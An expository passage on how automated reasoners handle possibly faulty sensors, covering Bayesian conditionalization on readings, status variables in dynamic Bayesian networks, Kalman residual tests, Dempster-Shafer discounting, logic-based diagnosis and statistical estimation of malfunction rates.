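The remaining option is to conditionalize on "the sensor reads 'overheating'", which makes the reading certain but leaves overheating itself uncertain. Delgrande takes this approach with a light sensor that is correct 80% of the time. If an agent has a credence of 0.5 that the light is on and the sensor reports "on", Bayes' theorem gives a new credence of 0.8. A second "on" report raises it to 0.94, assuming that the sensor's errors are independent.

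For this to handle a broken sensor, the program's model must also include a status variable for whether the sensor is working. The table compares the ways of recording the coolant sensor's alarm. The third and fourth columns show two alternatives for what happens next. In one, a hand thermometer with an error rate of 1 in 100 reads "normal", and in the other, the technician finds that the sensor had malfunctioned.

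| What the program records | Credence in overheating after the alarm | After a "normal" hand thermometer | After finding the sensor broken | Credence in a malfunction after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The coolant is overheating", as a fact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Overheating at 0.17 (Jeffrey's rule), or a ratio of 1,999 (virtual evidence) | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| "The sensor reads 'overheating'", with a status variable | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.83 |

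Only the program in the last row responds correctly to both kinds of later evidence. The hand thermometer reading also raises that program's credence in a malfunction from 0.83 to 0.998, which is good reason to send someone to check the sensor.

Conflicting readings don't contradict each other if the program records only what each device reads. "The sensor reads 'overheating'" and "the thermometer reads 'normal'" can both be true, and the program can treat both as certain while it calculates which device is more likely to be wrong. It would have to divide by zero only if its model gave zero probability to the combination of readings it received, which is a good reason to give every possible output at least a small probability.

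### When a reasoner may be wrong about its evidence

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that updating credences by conditionalizing on what one learns maximizes expected accuracy, where a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 for a truth or to 0 for a falsehood. Schoenfield's *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2017) shows that this result depends on two conditions. The things the agent might learn must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and the agent must be certain that whatever she learns is true. Together, these conditions mean that she is certain, for each thing she might learn, that she will learn it if and only if it is true.

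When either condition fails, the best rule by this standard is to conditionalize on the fact that one learned P, not on P itself. Schoenfield's conclusion is about what follows if rational updating is whatever maximizes expected accuracy, a view she doesn't defend.

If a program treats "the coolant is overheating" as what it learns from an alarm, it breaks the second condition, since five out of six alarms are false. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the credence and the truth. By this measure, a program that responds to every alarm with a credence of 1 has an average error of 0.83, compared with 0.14 for one that responds with a credence of 0.17.

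Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can be unsure what its evidence is. In *Updating for Externalists*, a 2018 draft of an article published in 2021, Gallow defines an internalist as someone who holds that your evidence always establishes what your total evidence is. An externalist denies this. A standard example for the externalist is Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock, seen briefly from far away. The glimpse establishes that the hand is within a certain range, but the viewer can't tell exactly what that range is.

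Gallow argues that externalists should give up conditionalization. Otherwise, as Bernhard Salow has shown, they could deliberately delude themselves by designing experiments guaranteed to raise their credence in a claim as high as they like, whether or not the claim is true. Gallow's alternative rule agrees with conditionalization whenever the evidence reveals what the total evidence is.

Other philosophers have tried to reconcile externalism with conditionalization. Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, does so by changing the principle that connects rational plans with rational updating. Meehan and Zhang, in a 2025 article in *The Philosophical Review*, add up expected accuracy across all learning situations instead of judging each one separately. They show that conditionalization is then the best of the "globally evidentially constant" rules, roughly those that respond to the same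 evidence in the same way wherever it occurs.

This dispute matters less for a digital sensor than for a distant clock. If the program is sure to receive exactly one of "overheating", "normal" and "no reading" each time, and to store it correctly, the possible readings meet both of Schoenfield's conditions. Conditionalizing on the reading is then the same as conditionalizing on having learned it. Nobody in the debate recommends that a program treat the content of a fallible reading as certain just because the sensor seldom fails.

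### Cromwell's rule and regularity

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic doesn't settle. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Philosophers discuss a closely related requirement called regularity, which Beddor states as requiring that only necessary truths receive a credence of 1. The main argument for both is the one about Ira: a reasoner that completely rules out a possibility can't learn that it was wrong to do so.

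Regularity is a weak requirement. Beddor points out that it would forbid Ira's certainty about the moon but allow a credence of 0.99, which is still absurd. Even so, stopping just short of certainty matters in practice. If the control program responded to an alarm with a credence of 0.999999, that would be a serious error, but four hand thermometers reading "normal" would lower it to about 0.01. No number of such readings could lower a credence of exactly 1.

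The best-known objections to regularity come from cases with infinitely many outcomes. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that an infinite run of heads from a fair coin must have a probability of exactly 0, although it is possible. The run consists of heads on the first toss followed by another infinite run of heads, so its probability should be half that of the later run. But the later run is the same kind of event and should have the same probability. Only 0 is equal to half of itself, even if we allow infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction. Alan Hájek has argued more generally that, whatever numbers we use for probabilities, some spaces have too many outcomes for all of them to have a positive probability.

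These objections to regularity as a universal law are strong, but they hardly affect the coolant sensor. It has two outputs, and its known malfunction rate puts the probability of a false alarm at about 1 in 2,000. Setting the chance of error to 0 would contradict that rate. A thermometer is only slightly more complicated. Any exact temperature on a continuous scale might have a probability of 0, but the thermometer rounds its output to a few digits, and the program only has to check whether the temperature is above some limit.

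### Errors in the log

Strictly, a program that conditionalizes on "the sensor reads 'overheating'" breaks Cromwell's rule too, because it assigns probability 1 to a claim that could have been false. A damaged cable or a software bug could put the wrong entry in the log. Weisberg notes that even "the jellybean looks red to me" is open to doubt if a neurology lab calls to tell the speaker that they are a poor judge of their own colour experiences.

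Schoenfield applies the same move to more cautious claims to a radio report. A listener could claim to have learned that it is raining in Singapore, or only that the radio is reporting rain, or only that they are having an experience of such a report. She argues that even the last claim may not be safe, since the experience could include a British accent or a slight pause that the listener fails to notice.

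An engineer can deal with the first few steps by adding them to the model. Suppose the log swaps one entry in a million. The program can then conditionalize on "the log contains 'overheating'" and treat the sensor's output as uncertain. This changes the credence in overheating from 0.1666 to 0.1663, which is too little to justify the extra step for this sensor. But if a sensor gave a false alarm on only 1 reading in 10 million, the log would cause about ten times as many false alarms as the sensor, and the credence after an alarm would drop from 0.999 to 0.989. It makes sense to model a possible error when it is large compared with the errors already in the model.

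The control program has to treat something as certain when it updates, and a sensible choice is whatever actually triggers the update. *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, a blog post, discusses agents who may mistake their real evidence for something similar and so must rely on a guess. When the state of the world determines the agent's guess, the best rule to plan on is to conditionalize on the set of possibilities in which the agent would make that guess. The control program should therefore conditionalize on the fact that this entry reached its updating routine, however it got there. Doubts about the cable, the log and the sensor then belong in the model, where later evidence can raise or lower them.

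A hardware fault could still corrupt the calculation, whatever the program conditionalizes on. A strict holist of the kind Weisberg describes would also object that one claim, that the entry arrived, remains beyond correction. But certainty that an entry arrived is far less dangerous than certainty that the coolant is overheating, because the program can treat the entry as certain and still conclude, after one reading from a hand thermometer, that the coolant is almost certainly fine.

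## How an automated reasoner can represent a sensor that may fail

Modeling the coolant sensor as giving a random output on 1 reading in 1,000 was enough to judge a single alarm. A program that reads the sensor all day also needs to model how long failures last, because a brief glitch and a permanent failure can look identical at first.

### The battery-meter robot

Russell and Norvig (2002), in *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time*, a draft chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, compare three sensor models for a robot's battery meter, which shows the charge as a whole number from 0 to 5. The robot's program uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same variables at every time step and links each step to the next. A transition model gives the probability of each charge level given the previous level, and a sensor model gives the probability of each meter reading given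 the true charge. At every step, the program predicts the charge and then uses Bayes' theorem to correct the prediction with the new reading.

The robot sits still and reads 5 twenty times in a row. The next reading is 0.

The first sensor model allows only for noise. Small errors are common and large ones extremely rare, so a full battery would almost never produce a reading of 0. A battery that was full a moment ago is also very unlikely to be empty now. But if a sudden drain is more probable than such a large error, the program's estimate after one 0 is that the battery is empty, and a second 0 makes this almost certain. If the cause was only a bump to the robot and the meter soon returns to 5, the estimate recovers quickly, but by then the robot may have sent a distress signal and shut down. Russell and Norvig point out that drivers avoid this mistake when the fuel warning light comes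 on in a sharp bend, because they know that fuel sloshes in the tank.

The second model adds transient failures, which come and go. It assigns a probability of 0.03 to the meter reading 0 when the battery is full. As long as a real discharge is much less probable than that, a single 0 barely changes the estimate of the battery's charge. However, the model treats each further 0 from a full battery as an independent failure, so a run of them soon becomes less probable than an empty battery. After five zeros, the estimated probability that the battery is empty is close to 1, even if the meter has permanently failed.

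The third model adds persistent failures, with a status variable that records whether the meter is broken. A working meter has a 0.001 chance of breaking at each step, and a broken one stays broken and always reads 0. A working meter can still produce the occasional false 0, as in the second model. The program never observes the status directly, so it infers both the status and the charge from the readings.

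### Three explanations for a run of zeros

A simplified version shows how the status variable changes the result. It has three explanations for a run of zeros: repeated blips, a broken meter and an empty battery. The probability of a sudden real discharge is an invented 0.00001, and any break or discharge happened just before the first 0. After n zeros, the three explanations have weights of 0.03ⁿ, 0.001 and 0.00001. Dividing each weight by the total gives its probability, so for a broken meter:

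P(broken | n zeros) = 0.001 / (0.03ⁿ + 0.001 + 0.00001)

The last column of the table leaves out the status variable, so that only blips and an empty battery can explain the zeros.

| Zeros in a row | Blips | Meter broken | Battery empty | Battery empty, no status variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
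| 4 | 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.998 |

After four zeros, the same readings lead to opposite conclusions with and without the status variable. Without it, the program cannot represent a dead meter, so it assigns the probability to the only remaining explanation that fits a long run of zeros.

More zeros can't distinguish a broken meter from an empty battery, because both produce a 0 every time. Their odds stay at 100 to 1, the ratio of the two priors. If sudden discharges were as common as breakages, the program would end up giving each a probability of about 0.5, however many zeros it received. It would then need other information to tell them apart, such as whether the robot can still drive.

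If the meter reads 5 again after two zeros, the probability that it is broken drops from 0.52 to 0, since a broken meter in this model can't read 5. If the zeros continue, the program has to estimate the charge without the meter. In Russell and Norvig's example, the program assumes the battery is discharging at the normal rate. That is reasonable for a while, but the real charge could drift far from the estimate before anyone noticed.

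### How long a fault lasts

Nicholson and Brady (2013) had already used a status variable in this way in *Sensor Validation using Dynamic Belief Networks*, which dates from 1992. They track a robot in a laboratory that light beams divide into regions. Each beam's sensor reports when something crosses it and in which direction. In their basic network, these reports are always correct when a single object crosses, so the network rejects two incompatible reports as impossible evidence.

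Their first repair gives each report a 0.99 chance of being correct. In one test, a single object is in one of four regions in a row, with a beam between each pair of neighbours. The first beam reports a crossing from region 1 to region 2, and then the third beam reports a crossing from region 4 to region 3. At least one report must be wrong if no crossing went undetected, and the network assigns a probability of about 0.48 to each of regions 2 and 3. After two more reports from the third beam, it assigns a probability of 0.996 that the first report was false. The network could revise this probability because it had stored the report, not the crossing, as evidence.

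This repair handles bad reports but doesn't explain them, so Nicholson and Brady add a status variable for each sensor and link it from one step to the next. A working sensor becomes defective with probability d, and a defective one recovers with probability X. Suppose the robot starts in region 1 and the sensor between regions 3 and 4 immediately reports a crossing. That sensor must be defective. If it had a 0.01 chance of being defective at the start, and d is also 0.01, the prior probability that it started out working and then failed is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The network therefore gives a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099) = 0.5025 that the fault was there from the beginning.

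Over a long period, a sensor with these two probabilities is defective for a share d/(d + X) of its readings. The coolant sensor's malfunction rate of 1 in 1,000 could therefore result from independent glitches that each last for one reading, or from faults that start about once in 100,000 readings and last for 100 readings on average. After an alarm, the probability of a malfunction is 0.83 in both cases. The probability that the next reading comes from a malfunctioning sensor is 0.001 with independent glitches, but still about 0.83 with the longer faults. A program needs more than the malfunction rate to decide whether to distrust the next reading.

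An intermittent fault, such as a loose connection, is harder to represent. Nicholson and Brady found a drawback to giving X a value above 0. If the network infers that a sensor was defective at one step and working at the next, it can't take the earlier fault into account at the step after that, whereas a technician would still suspect the loose connection. Their alternative is to let the sensor stay defective but sometimes give correct reports. In the battery example, a single reading of 5 would then no longer prove that the meter was sound.

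de Kleer, Do and colleagues (2008), in *A framework for continuously estimating persistent and intermittent failure probabilities*, comment that almost all earlier work on model-based diagnosis had concentrated on persistent faults, although intermittent ones are some of the hardest to diagnose. One of their examples is a printer that produces one blank page in 1,000. That is a low malfunction rate, but they consider it unacceptable, and a technician who prints a few test pages will probably see nothing wrong.

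The program can also use a status variable to record maintenance. When someone reports that a sensor has been replaced, Nicholson and Brady disconnect its current status from its earlier status and give it a new prior based on how much they trust the report.

### Residual tests in Kalman filters

A Kalman filter also alternates between predicting and correcting, but it stores much less. For a single quantity such as a temperature, it keeps a best estimate and a variance, which measures the uncertainty. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, under which huge errors are practically impossible.

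Suppose the coolant sensor reported degrees instead of "overheating" or "normal". The filter predicts 60°C with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the sensor's noise also has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the reading is 90°C. The filter weights the prediction and the reading by their precision:

new estimate = (reading × prediction variance + prediction × sensor variance) / (prediction variance + sensor variance)

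Both variances are 1, so the new estimate is 75°C. The new variance is the product of the two variances divided by their sum, which is 0.5 whatever the reading was. The filter's uncertainty has therefore fallen, even though neither the prediction nor the reading supports a temperature of 75°C.

A residual test prevents this by first comparing the reading with the prediction. The difference, called the residual, is 30 degrees. Its expected standard deviation is about 1.4 degrees, so the reading is 21 standard deviations from the prediction. Nicholson and Brady describe the usual threshold, a validation gate, which might be set at 2 standard deviations. The filter discards readings outside the gate, including roughly 1 in 20 good ones.

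The test takes little computation and can catch failures that nobody described in advance, but it can't distinguish a sensor fault from a real change in the coolant. If a hose bursts and the temperature actually jumps to 90°C, the filter will discard a correct and important reading. Tracking systems sometimes respond to an outlier by starting a second track at that reading and dropping it if later readings don't support it.

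The filter also can't discard readings indefinitely, because its prediction becomes less certain at each step and the gate widens. If the prediction variance grows by 1 per step, a sensor stuck at 90°C will pass the gate after about 220 rejected readings, and the estimate will then move almost all the way to 90°C. Nicholson and Brady object that such methods can respond to gross changes only by reporting increasing uncertainty.

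A switching Kalman filter runs several filters in parallel and weights each by how well it fits the data. Russell and Norvig's example uses separate filters for an aircraft flying straight, turning left and turning right. An engineer could likewise run one filter for a working sensor and another for a dead one. This amounts to adding a variable for the sensor's status, since a switching filter is a special case of a dynamic Bayesian network.

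### Discounting in Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory generalizes probability and can represent ignorance separately. A reasoner distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. Mass on the set {overheating} supports overheating, while mass on the full set {overheating, normal}, written Θ, supports neither in particular.

Glenn Shafer's discounting rule weakens a report according to the reliability of its source. Let β be the degree of belief that the source is reliable, and m(A) the mass that its report gives to a set A. As *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) explains, the rule multiplies every mass by the reliability and transfers the remainder to Θ:

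new m(A) = β × m(A), for every set A other than Θ

new m(Θ) = β × m(Θ) + (1 − β)

The reasoner accepts the report in full when β is 1 and ignores it when β is 0. For an alarm from the coolant sensor, β is 0.999, so the rule assigns a mass of 0.999 to overheating and 0.001 to Θ. The correct credence in overheating is 0.17. The rule overstates this because it has no term for the base rate.

An engineer can supply the base rate as a second piece of evidence, with a mass of 0.0001 on overheating and 0.9999 on normal. Dempster's rule then combines the two pieces of evidence by multiplying their masses, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. The resulting mass on overheating is 0.09. This is correct if a failed sensor always reads "overheating", but not if it does so only half the time. Discounting records how often a source fails but not what it outputs when it does, so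 it in effect assumes that a failed sensor would have given the same reading anyway.

Discounting is more useful for handling conflict. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) notes that Dempster's rule can't combine logically contradictory evidence, and that discounting can make the combination possible. If the coolant sensor reads "overheating", a hand thermometer reads "normal", and the program accepts both in full, every combination is contradictory and the rule has no mass left to rescale. Discounting the readings with reliabilities of 0.999 for the sensor and 0.99 for the thermometer gives a mass of 0.91 to overheating and 0.09 to normal. The program can then continue, but without the base rate it favours the device with the better record. The credence in overheating should be about 0.002.

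Contextual discounting restores part of the failure model by using a separate reliability for each possible true state. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) uses this method to combine several kinds of medical scan. A sensor that heat can damage might have a reliability of 0.9 when the coolant is overheating and 0.999 when it isn't.

Discounting is a reasonable choice for a new source with no track record and no sensible base rate, because precise probabilities would be guesses. An operator who has a track record or a base rate loses information by leaving it out.

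### Assuming that components are normal

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) uses logic instead of probabilities. The reasoner stores a logical description of how each component behaves when it is normal, and assumes that every component is normal until an observation contradicts this. It then looks for diagnoses, which are sets of components, with no unnecessary members, whose abnormality would remove the contradiction.

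One of Reiter's examples has three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier computes 3 × 2 and should output 6. The first adder adds the first two products and the second adds the last two, so both should output 12. The second adder does, but the first outputs 10. There are four diagnoses. The first multiplier or the first adder could be faulty on its own. The second multiplier could also be faulty, but because it feeds both adders, either the third multiplier or the second adder must then be faulty too for the second adder to output 12.

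A technician now measures the second multiplier and finds an output of 5. This rules out all four diagnoses, and four new ones replace them, each with three faulty components. This kind of reasoning is nonmonotonic, which means new information can overturn earlier conclusions as well as add to them. A default assumption is much safer than a fact stored with a credence of 1, because the reasoner can withdraw the assumption when evidence conflicts with it.

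Reiter's method also needs no model of how components fail. An abnormal component may output anything, so the method can accommodate an unanticipated fault as easily as a familiar one. *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis* places this approach at one extreme of the field, where the reasoner uses only knowledge of how things normally work. Approaches at the other extreme use only knowledge of faults and their symptoms.

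The drawback is that the method often can't determine which diagnosis to believe. A coolant alarm alone is consistent with a normal sensor, so a reasoner that assumes the sensor is normal concludes that the coolant is overheating. If its description also includes the rule that a normal cooling circuit keeps the coolant cool, the alarm produces two diagnoses, an abnormal sensor and an abnormal circuit. Reiter's definition treats them equally, although an abnormal sensor is about five times as probable. He does consider single faults more likely than multiple ones, because components normally fail independently, and he credits de Kleer and Williams with a method for calculating the probabilities of different diagnoses.

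Assumptions of normality also accumulate. A reasoner that assumes each of 1,000 sensors is working has assumed that they all are, but if each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of malfunctioning, the probability of that is only 0.37. (This is a form of the lottery paradox.)

### Noisy sensors in a logic of action

An automated reasoner can also combine logic and probability. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018) extend work they first presented in 1995. They add probability to the situation calculus, a logic that represents the state of the world by the sequence of actions that led to it. Their robot gives a weight to each situation it considers possible. After each sensor reading, it updates these weights by Bayes' theorem, using a likelihood function that gives the probability of that reading at each true distance.

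The weights let the robot learn more from its readings than it could by logic alone. In their earlier version, Bacchus and colleagues imagine a sensor with a maximum error of 2 units whose readings all lie between 2.8 and 3.1. The robot can deduce that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8. Any number of further readings of 3 would leave that range unchanged, but with a suitable likelihood function they would make a value close to 3 more probable.

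The logical part makes it easy to state when errors are likely. In one example, the errors in a robot's movements have a standard deviation of 2.4 on a slippery surface and 0.5 elsewhere. A programmer could similarly state that the coolant sensor malfunctions more often after a power cut. The reasoner would then give its readings less weight after a power cut, instead of applying an average malfunction rate all year.

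### Failures that the model leaves out

A probabilistic model can account for only the failures it includes. In another example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot starts with a credence of 1/2 that its position is 10, and 1/8 for each of 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor is exact half the time and otherwise wrong by 1 in either direction. After a reading of 11, the credences in 10, 11 and 12 are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and those in 8 and 9 are 0. These credences are correct if the sensor is never wrong by more than 1. But if the sensor malfunctioned and the robot is really at 8, no later reading can raise the credence in 8 above 0 while the robot stays there. The error model implied that the sensor can't fail, even though the programmer never entered that as a fact.

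A status variable doesn't remove this problem. In Russell and Norvig's persistent failure model, a broken meter always reads 0. If a real meter freezes at 5 instead, every new reading rules out the only kind of breakage in the model. The program therefore treats the meter as certain to be working while the battery runs down, and the robot stops without warning. Because the model handles the expected failure very well, its designers could easily trust it too much.

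Leaving a real-world event out of the model causes the opposite mistake. Nicholson and Brady assume that their network represents every object in the laboratory. If an unexpected visitor walked through a beam, the network would have to treat the report as false and attribute it to a faulty sensor. If the network were also built on the assumption that defective sensors never recover, it would keep treating a working sensor as defective until someone reported a repair.

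An approximate calculation can omit a sensor failure even when the model includes it. Twenty sensors that may each be working or broken have about a million combinations of states, and Russell and Norvig explain that exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as the number of such variables grows. Programs therefore use approximations such as particle filtering, which follows a limited number of sampled scenarios and concentrates on those that fit the readings. If a program follows 1,000 scenarios and a meter has a 0.001 chance of breaking at each step, then when the real meter breaks, there is a 0.37 chance that it breaks in none of the scenarios at that step.

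An engineer can reserve some probability for unknown failures, but has to decide how they would behave. Suppose the battery meter jams at 2 while the battery is full. A real drop to 2 has a probability of 0.00001, and the engineer gives "some other failure" a probability of 0.0001. If the engineer assumes that a meter with an unknown failure outputs random whole numbers from 0 to 5, the probability of an unknown failure falls from about 0.6 after the first reading of 2 to about 0.2 after the second and 0.04 after the third, because random numbers rarely repeat. If the engineer instead assumes that the meter has jammed at an unknown number, the probability stays at about 0.6.

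As a further safeguard, the program can monitor how well its whole model predicts the readings by calculating the probability the model assigned to the last hundred, which takes little extra work. For the frozen meter, this probability would start to fall once the battery should have dropped to 4 but the readings were still 5. If it falls far below its usual level, the program should ask someone to inspect the meter, even if its status variable does not indicate a fault.

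## How well the malfunction rate itself can be known

Operators usually estimate a malfunction rate, such as the coolant sensor's 1 in 1,000, from a record of past readings checked against the true values. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* distinguishes a system's actual probability of failure, which is generally unknown, from the probability an assessor can justify with evidence. For very reliable components, the two can differ greatly because the record contains few or no failures.

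### The rule of three

Suppose a technician checks 1,000 readings from a new coolant sensor and finds no malfunctions. If each reading independently has a probability p of being a malfunction, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. A sensor with a malfunction rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass this check 37% of the time, so the technician can't rule that rate out. A sensor with a rate of 1 in 100 would pass only about 4 times in 100,000.

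Engineers commonly draw the line at the rate that would give a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean readings, the 95% upper bound on the malfunction rate is about 3 in 1,000.

A 95% confidence bound of 3 in 1,000 means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Calculating the probability of the rate itself requires a prior, as it did for the alarm.

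### Laplace's rule and the choice of prior

The usual prior for an unknown rate is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and whose mean is a/(a + b). It is convenient because a record of k malfunctions in n readings has a likelihood of the same form, pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two adds k to a and n − k to b, so the new estimate is:

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The numbers a and b therefore work like malfunctions and correct readings that the engineer counted before the test. Setting both to 1 makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand, and the estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. For 1,000 readings with no malfunctions, it gives 1 in 1,002.

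That estimate is a third of the rule-of-three bound because it averages the possible rates, while the bound is near the top of their range. With the uniform prior, the rate has a 95% probability of being below about 3 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues note that the uniform prior and the classical method require almost the same number of failure-free tests, always differing by one.

The table compares the uniform prior with two others. The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for someone with little information, and the last row shows the prior of an engineer who already expects a very good sensor.

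| Prior | Estimate before testing | After 0 malfunctions in 1,000 readings | 95% upper bound after 0 in 1,000 | After 100 malfunctions in 100,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1, b = 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,002 | 3.0 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,002 | 1.9 in 1,000 | 1 in 995 |
| Optimistic (a = 1, b = 9,999) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 0.3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,089 |

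The three engineers nearly agree after 100 malfunctions, but after a record with no malfunctions their estimates differ by a factor of 11, and the record doesn't show which is right. For a single alarm, only the estimate matters, because the probability that this reading is a malfunction is the average of the possible rates. If a malfunctioning sensor still reads "overheating" half the time, the credence in overheating after an alarm is 0.17 with the uniform prior, 0.29 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.69 with the optimistic one.

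A uniform prior over the malfunction rate is itself an assumption about the sensor. Someone who held it would expect a new sensor to malfunction on half its readings, which hardly anyone believes about a sensor they have just bought.

### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

The rule of three also gives the length of test needed to support a claimed malfunction rate p, which is n = 3/p failure-free readings. A rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 readings, or about two days at one reading a minute. The rate of 1 in 495,000 that would make a single coolant alarm 99% credible takes nearly 1.5 million readings, or almost three years. A rate of one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

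Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. They calculated that the expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years when testing one unit. Testing 10,000 units in parallel would still take 114 years, and they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than 10.

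One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates the drop in a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experimental program the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

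Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. A program that takes one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if each run took a tenth of a second. A flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves little time. The tester also has to check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has this probability of surviving another t hours:

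t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a test with no failures, the chance of running for the same length of time again without failure is therefore one half. If the test lasted 1,000 hours, the chance of a million more hours without failure is about 1 in 1,000. An engineer who puts that chance at one half after such a short test must have believed roughly the same thing before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined other grounds for such a belief, including a good development method. They apply Laplace's rule to the method too. If all eight earlier products of a method met their targets, the probability that the ninth will is only 9/10, and that assumes the ninth is like the others. Fixing a fault also helps less than one might hope, because the fix may introduce a new one.

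Large fleets can accumulate the necessary operating hours, but only after people have come to depend on the product. Littlewood and Strigini cite the US Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing can't establish the malfunction rate, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may contain beliefs that nobody could defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the engineer states only beliefs they can justify, then takes the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

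Zhao and colleagues use a single main belief: the engineer has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The engineer wants to show that the rate is below some looser bound p. After n failure-free readings, the worst prior puts probability θ on the goal itself and the rest on a rate at the bound. The engineer's confidence that the sensor meets the bound is then at least:

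θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal for the coolant sensor is a malfunction rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. An engineer who starts out 90% confident that the sensor meets the goal needs about 830 readings without a malfunction to be 95% confident that it meets the bound, far fewer than the 3,000 from the rule of three. An engineer who starts out only 10% confident needs about 5,700.

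Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. The lower figure depends on evidence from before the road test, such as verification of a simple backup system.

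No amount of testing with this method can justify a bound stricter than ε, because the stated belief allows the rate to be exactly ε. An engineer who wants to claim 1 in 100,000 for the coolant sensor needs grounds for some belief about rates that low.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the method's conservatism is relative. The result is the worst case for a particular claim, given the observations, the stated beliefs and the statistical model. If the model is wrong, the true worst case may be worse.

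Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, dropped the assumption that tests are certainly independent. Their assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 10,000, but suspects that successes may come in long runs. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises and then falls.

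A long run of clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system. A system that independently fails once in 100,000 demands has only about 1 chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests, so after a million clean tests the assessor should wonder whether the tests were too easy or whether someone missed the failures. If the system might have no faults, confidence levels off rather than falling, since a perfect system would pass any number of tests. With 70% confidence in perfection and a 10% suspicion that successes are correlated, the worst-case limit is about 88%, and only another kind of evidence could raise it.

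*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how the detail in an operating log affects confidence in a car's safety monitor. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As long as it never fails, a log that doesn't distinguish the two is as good as one that does. After one failure, the difference can be enormous. If the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred and can't rule out that a good monitor never fails that way, then in the worst case the failure proves that the monitor isn't good, and no amount of failure-free running restores the assessor's confidence.

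After a failure, an assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure does regain confidence, but slowly. If the failure comes after about 900 billion correct classifications, the assessor needs roughly 10 trillion more. When the same analysis combines the two kinds of failure, it requires only about a thousandth as many. An operator whose log records only "malfunction", without saying which kind, could therefore make the most cautious calculation available and still be too optimistic.

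### When the record doesn't fit the reading at hand

An engineer applying even a well-estimated malfunction rate to a particular reading has to choose a reference class, the set of past readings to which this one belongs. Narrowing the class from all readings by this model of sensor to those taken by this sensor, this month, in this heat makes it a better match but may leave very few readings in it.

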